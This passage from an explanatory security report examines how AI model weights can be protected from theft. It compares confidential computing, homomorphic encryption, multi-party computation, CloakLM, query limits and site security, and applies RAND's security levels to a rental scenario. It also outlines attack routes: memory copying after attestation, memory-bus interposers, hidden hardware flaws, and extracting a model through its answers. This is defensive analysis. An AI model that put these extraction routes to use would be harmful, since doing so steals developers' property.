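The attacks that read all of a VM's memory come closest to model extraction. That memory holds the weights of a model running on the CPU, and even when the model runs on a GPU, the VM decrypts the weights in its own memory before sending them across the encrypted link. An operator who turned on debug mode just after attestation could copy the weights as they loaded, or take the key that decrypts them. GPU confidential computing would not prevent this, because it relies on the confidential VM. No team has tried this with a large model, but it would require only well-timed copying and no new hardware attack.

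In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues ran a language-model application outside a TEE and still passed attestation. With other applications, they obtained secrets meant only for protected machines. A model owner's key service would be open to the same kind of attack unless it also checked the processor against an approved list.

Skyfall and StackWarp would take more work. The adversary would have to find the weight key among fragments of leftover data with Skyfall, or adapt StackWarp to the program that loads the model. Kraken is much further from extracting a model, because the adversary would have to repeat a difficult measurement for billions of weights.

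### The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks

Intel and AMD fix software-only attacks but generally not those that require equipment on the memory bus. Intel states in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

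The exclusion makes some sense if the model owner trusts the datacenter's physical security and worries mainly about remote intruders or dishonest administrators. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, accept any machine that presents a valid report, wherever it is. De Meulemeester and colleagues also note that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider.

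The difference matters most to a model owner when the machine is on a customer's premises, because the customer controls both the software and the building and can install an interposer without bribing anyone. In a large provider's datacenter, the owner must trust the provider to guard the site, although a TEE was meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

### What money still buys

Equipment is no longer much of an obstacle. The parts for Battering RAM, DDRop and TEE.fail together cost under about $1,210, while the older estimate for recording memory traffic alone was $170,000. A large budget now helps mainly with access, expertise and time.

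De Meulemeester and colleagues say an adversary could gain physical access through rogue technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, or compulsion by law enforcement. An interposer installed before a server reaches the datacenter would get past the building's guards. Many of these routes are easier for a government than for a criminal group.

A well-funded adversary can also hire people to find unpublished flaws and keep them secret. Two researchers discovered Staleus and three discovered Fabricked, and such an adversary could employ far more. Staleus affected a processor that AMD launched in 2022, but AMD learned of the flaw only in September 2025. An adversary who had found it earlier could have used it for almost three years without touching the hardware, even on fully updated servers.

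Third, a well-funded adversary can practise on identical machines and destroy some of them. The $159 cost of DDRop excludes the failed versions that came before the finished design. Developing a way to open a GPU package and reach the unencrypted weights in high-bandwidth memory would also involve failed attempts. At about $30,000 for an H100, ruining ten GPUs would cost $300,000, a small amount for a state that wanted a leading model. No one has publicly demonstrated such a method on a running GPU, so it is unknown whether any would work.

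## How does strong isolation compare with other ways to protect a model?

Strong isolation means running the whole model under GPU confidential computing, with data-oblivious code where memory accesses would leak secrets. It is the only defence compared here that hides a large model's weights from the host operator while running at a speed users would accept. But it does not stop customers from using a model's answers to copy it, and attacks such as TEE.fail show that it can fail against people who open the server. Other defences address these weaknesses, and some that look like substitutes for a TEE protect something else.

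| Defence | Whom it stops | Cost | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU confidential computing | Host operator using software; other tenants | About 1–3% of throughput when well configured | Chip makers, up-to-date firmware and whoever guards the site |
| Data-oblivious code | Host operator watching memory accesses | About 1% for an image classifier; far more for large table lookups | The compiler and the TEE |
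| Homomorphic encryption | Server operator who wants users' prompts | 94.5 seconds to read a 128-token prompt with 8 billion weights | The server, which normally holds readable weights |
| Multi-party computation | Any one of the computing parties | Minutes to hours per token, projected for 70 billion weights | That the parties do not collude |
| *CloakLM* | Eavesdroppers outside the serving machine's software | No measurable slowdown per step; slower loading | Host operating system, hypervisor and drivers |
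| Query limits and detection | Customers | Refusals and delays for some honest users | That one adversary cannot pass for many customers |
| Site security | People with physical access | Guards, construction and restrictive working rules | The guards and their employer |

### Cryptographic inference

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read, so it needs no trusted chip. Let E(x) be the encrypted form of x. A server that receives E(x₁) and E(x₂) can compute the first hidden sum of the earlier toy network:

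2 × E(x₁) − E(x₂) = E(2x₁ − x₂)

Only the user has the key to decrypt the result. The server cannot read x₁ or x₂, but it has to be able to read the weights, 2 and −1.

Homomorphic encryption is usually applied only to the prompt, which leaves the model exposed to the host operator. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose open-source system Themis runs Llama 3 on encrypted prompts, state that they do not protect the weights. The user even needs a copy of the model's embedding table to look up the prompt's embeddings before encrypting them. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, promise to keep the weights confidential from the customer, but not from the server that hosts the model. An owner could encrypt the weights as well, but the server would then have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which is slower than multiplying them by unencrypted weights.

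Systems that compute on encrypted data already need too much computation for most services. CKKS, the encryption scheme they use for most of their work, can only add and multiply, so the program has to approximate steps such as softmax. Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and restoring that capacity takes a slow operation called bootstrapping.

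*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Llama 3 with 8 billion weights took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. An unprotected H100 has to read about 16 gigabytes of weights for the same task, which takes 4.8 milliseconds at its full memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. By that estimate, encryption makes this step up to 20,000 times slower on one H100.

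Fan and colleagues had needed 366.4 seconds on one H100 two months earlier, but the two systems use different approximations, so the gap does not measure progress in cryptography alone. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable.

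These times cover only the prompt. Each further token of the answer requires another pass through the model, in which softmax and similar steps take most of the time. In one example from Yu and colleagues, softmax over 1,024 positions took 44.1 seconds with the CKKS encryption scheme alone. Moving one of the softmax operations to a second scheme reduced this to 22.2 seconds.

Secure multi-party computation can hide the weights from the machines that use them. It splits each secret number into shares and gives them to different parties. Suppose one cloud provider holds (7, −4) and another holds (−5, 3). The shares add up to the first hidden unit's weights, (2, −1). For the input (2, 1), the providers compute

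7 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 10

−5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = −7

and the two results add up to the correct sum, 3. Real systems calculate with remainders so that each share looks random on its own. In this simple version both providers see the input, and hiding it takes extra messages. So does the rule max(0, s), because neither provider knows whether the sum is positive. A large model needs an enormous number of such exchanges.

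The protection disappears if the two providers pool their shares. Most published systems also assume that every party follows the protocol. In the most common arrangement, the two parties are the customer and the model's server, so the server still has the weights. To hide the weights from a cloud provider, a model owner needs the less common arrangement, in which independent companies hold the shares.

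The largest model Das and colleagues found under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights. They project that a model with 70 billion would take minutes to hours per token and need terabytes of communication for a one-time set-up. Cryptographic inference is therefore currently an option only for small models or for tasks that can wait, whereas NVIDIA's confidential GPUs already run models with hundreds of billions of weights.

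### CloakLM's scrambled memory

*CloakLM*, from June 2026, addresses a narrower problem. An adversary has obtained raw bytes from a GPU's memory or from the PCIe link and must work out which bytes belong to which layer. To make this harder, the software breaks up the usual orderly layout in three ways:

- It loads the layers in random order, so the sequence of transfers no longer follows the structure of the model.
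- It scatters each layer across the GPU's memory in pages of 2 megabytes, and can reshuffle them later. The GPU's address tables keep track of the pages, so the model runs unchanged.
- It fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with meaningless transfers, which obscure the real ones and slow down anyone copying memory over the link.

In a test with Llama 3.1, the defence cut the share of address ranges backed by neighbouring physical pages from 91% to 2.4%. The researchers then attacked their own system, assuming an adversary who knew the architecture and had one correct input-output pair. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without the defence, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. The defence also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes over the link from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

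The researchers measured no slowdown in individual steps of the model. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. The paper summarises this as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but these times fit that rate only if each weight takes up one byte. If each takes up two, the delay is about 0.6 seconds per gigabyte.

Reshuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. If the model stopped for this every 1,500 steps, and each step took 20 milliseconds, the pauses would add about 5% to the running time. The paper reports stable performance at that frequency, so the actual slowdown may be smaller.

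The stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". By the paper's standard, the defence succeeds if rebuilding the model takes more effort than training an equivalent one. The tests do not show that it meets this standard, because the simulated adversary mainly tried different orders for blocks of memory. Each 2-megabyte page still holds about a million readable weights. If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, an adversary could probably work out where each page belongs by comparing it with the public weights, much as researchers did against scrambled weights in partial shielding. This is an inference, since nobody has published such an attack on this system.

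The defence also trusts the host's operating system and hypervisor, so it does not protect against the host operator. It suits an owner who controls the server but not the hardware around it, and whose GPUs lack a confidential mode. The paper justifies a software-only approach partly on the grounds that confidential computing has an overhead of 10 to 20%. That argument is weaker on a well-configured Blackwell server, where the overhead is closer to 1 to 3%.

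### Query limits and detection

Only the service can limit what customers collect from a model's answers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives the most detailed recommendations, sorting protective measures into five security levels (SLs). SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. Query limits and monitoring for imitation attempts first appear at SL3.

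RAND recommends a limit on each account's rate of use and estimates that, even at 100 tokens per second, extracting all the weights would probably take months. An imitation needs much less information than that. At 100 tokens per second, one account can collect

100 × 86,400 = 8.64 million tokens

in a day, or about 17,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A rate limit that protects the exact weights may therefore do little to stop an imitation.

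Providers can try to detect extraction by looking for unusual numbers of queries, types of question or connection patterns. An adversary can divide its queries among many accounts, so RAND advises providers to combine evidence across each user's sessions and across all users at a given time. The system can then refuse to answer or suspend the accounts. A patient adversary whose questions resemble ordinary use would be harder to find. RAND considers these AI-specific measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

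RAND's measures for SL4 include adding small random changes to outputs, such as the token probabilities that some services report. This would make it harder to calculate weights from precise scores, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's models. It would do less to stop someone from training an imitation on text alone, because the answers have to remain useful.

Detection can also conflict with privacy. If a service promises that even the model's developer cannot read prompts, the developer cannot inspect them for signs of copying. The detector would have to run inside the TEE and output only its result.

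RAND also proposes a limit on everything that leaves the protected machines, which could stop someone who has already broken in. At SL4, the hardware should restrict total output per year to a small share of the model's size, such as 5%. For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,585 bytes per second. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 entries takes about 2.1 bytes, so the limit allows roughly 750 tokens per second for the entire installation. A single GPU running a small model can produce more than ten times that. This arithmetic helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether honest users could tolerate them.

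### Site security

Chip makers generally exclude equipment on the memory bus from their guarantees, so somebody has to keep such equipment out of the building. RAND's requirements rise with each level:

- **SL2:** Guards admit only authorised people. RAND considers an ordinary cloud datacenter sufficient.
- **SL3:** Every route to the machines passes at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Staff search for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and for unauthorised devices about once a month.
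- **SL4:** No individual or pair can reach the machines without further approval, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near them.
- **SL5:** Everyone is under supervision, and staff regularly inspect the devices themselves.

The last requirement matters most against an attack like DDRop. A search of the room would probably miss an interposer inside a server. With monthly inspections, the interposer could stay in place for weeks, long enough to copy a model.

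Metal shielding reduces the electromagnetic emissions that neither a TEE nor oblivious code can hide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that existing standards rarely recommend enough emission control for unclassified sites.

Guards help only if the model's owner trusts whoever employs them, so they offer little assurance when the suspected adversary runs the building. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls so that outsiders can verify a site's physical security. This could also help to establish where a machine is, which ordinary attestation does not.

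### What RAND recommends about confidential computing

RAND places confidential computing at SL4, with the qualification "when available". SL5 includes every measure from the lower levels, so the recommendation applies there too. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly on its importance, although RAND judged the GPU version not ready for production in mid-2024. It also set three conditions:

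- The TEE must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only audited and signed code, which may output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

Current products fail the first condition. RAND noted this about GPUs in 2024, and vendors have not extended their guarantees since. The key-release design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic also departs from the second condition, because a separate service stores the weight key and sends it to each approved machine. This makes it practical to run many copies of a model, but it gives a thief another place to steal the key from. An owner who just turns on confidential mode therefore meets only part of RAND's SL4 recommendation.

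RAND revised the report in June 2024, correcting formatting and adding material on attacks, but announced no change to this advice. In March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turned RAND's top level into a draft standard. The draft, by an independent task force, assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

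The draft calls for accelerators that protect the weights even if the host is compromised or someone physically attacks the hardware. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU. Since such features take years to develop, the draft recommends that AI companies press chip makers for them now. It also requires shielded racks, a network with no outside connections, and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

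In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not currently achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models are now possible with proven technology. They would use strict partitions between systems and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. They would also have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

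RAND may also be developing a formal standard for a lower level. The US standards agency NIST (2026) listed a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop.

### What developers and cloud providers deploy

A confidential service can protect the model, the users' data or both, and companies do not always say which. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) distinguishes between the model's owner, the user and the cloud provider. Hiding either the prompts or the weights from the provider does not necessarily hide the other.

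Cloud companies already rent out the necessary hardware. The speed tests described earlier used confidential H100s from Google and Microsoft. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* promises that even administrators with full privileges cannot access the data or models inside, but this does not hold on servers with unpatched firmware. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system customers can build to run a proprietary language model on such GPUs and protect both its weights and its users' data.

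Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published in 2025 alongside the design with Pattern Labs, describes early research into protecting both weights and user data. A small loader program would decrypt the weights, never release them, and run only code that several engineers had reviewed. But not all of Anthropic's accelerators fully supported confidential computing, and there was no well-established way to share encrypted host memory with an accelerator. In the meantime, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. This interim design would limit what a compromised program on the server could do, but it would not protect the weights from a dishonest host operator.

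Much of the difficulty comes from the variety of hardware. The Substack writer elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's own AI chips, and that the TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when the article appeared, in or after November 2025. A model that runs on all of these chips is only as well protected as it is on the least secure one.

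There is also little evidence that other leading developers protect their weights this way. Hornetz and colleagues listed Apple and OpenAI, along with Anthropic, among the companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, but the list does not show what each one protects. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is meant to keep users' messages private.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 technology managers in which 75% said their organisations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18% used it in production. The survey covers all kinds of data, so it doesn't show how many organisations protect models this way. In *Security*, another talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, below the level at which RAND calls for confidential computing,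 but notes that no company has stated its level publicly.

### A developer renting GPUs from a provider it does not fully trust

Suppose a company has trained a model with 70 billion weights from scratch and needs 100 rented GPUs to serve it. The company worries that the GPU provider's staff might copy the weights.

Most of the alternatives are unsuitable here. Homomorphic encryption would normally give the provider readable weights. Multi-party computation would hide them, but it would require a second, independent provider and take minutes or more per token. CloakLM is secure only if the hypervisor can be trusted, and the provider controls the hypervisor. Partial shielding needs a public model that can be left outside the TEE, and in this case there is none. This leaves GPU confidential computing, preferably on Blackwell, which also encrypts the links between GPUs.

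By the earlier calculation, a 3% loss of throughput adds four GPUs, worth about $120,000 at the H100's price. If a theft would cost the company $100 million, the extra GPUs pay for themselves once they reduce the probability of theft by

120,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.12 percentage points

Adapting the software adds to the cost, and newer GPUs may cost more, but even ten times the cost would require a reduction of only 1.2 points.

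The company should keep the key service out of the provider's control and have it reject outdated firmware and any processor not on an approved list. It should put rate limits and detection inside the attested program and avoid returning detailed token scores. If the provider offers NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, the company can also run without the provider's hypervisor, which the software attacks on AMD servers relied on.

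How much protection the company needs depends on whom it distrusts. If it fears a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator without physical access to the machines, this arrangement removes most of the risk. If it fears technicians, it also needs a contract that guarantees a separate locked room, two-person access and regular inspections of the servers, preferably by its own staff. If it fears the provider's management, or a government that could compel the provider to cooperate, no current TEE is enough, because that adversary controls the hardware and the guards. In that case, the company should run its most valuable model at a site it guards itself and rent GPUs only for models it could accept losing.
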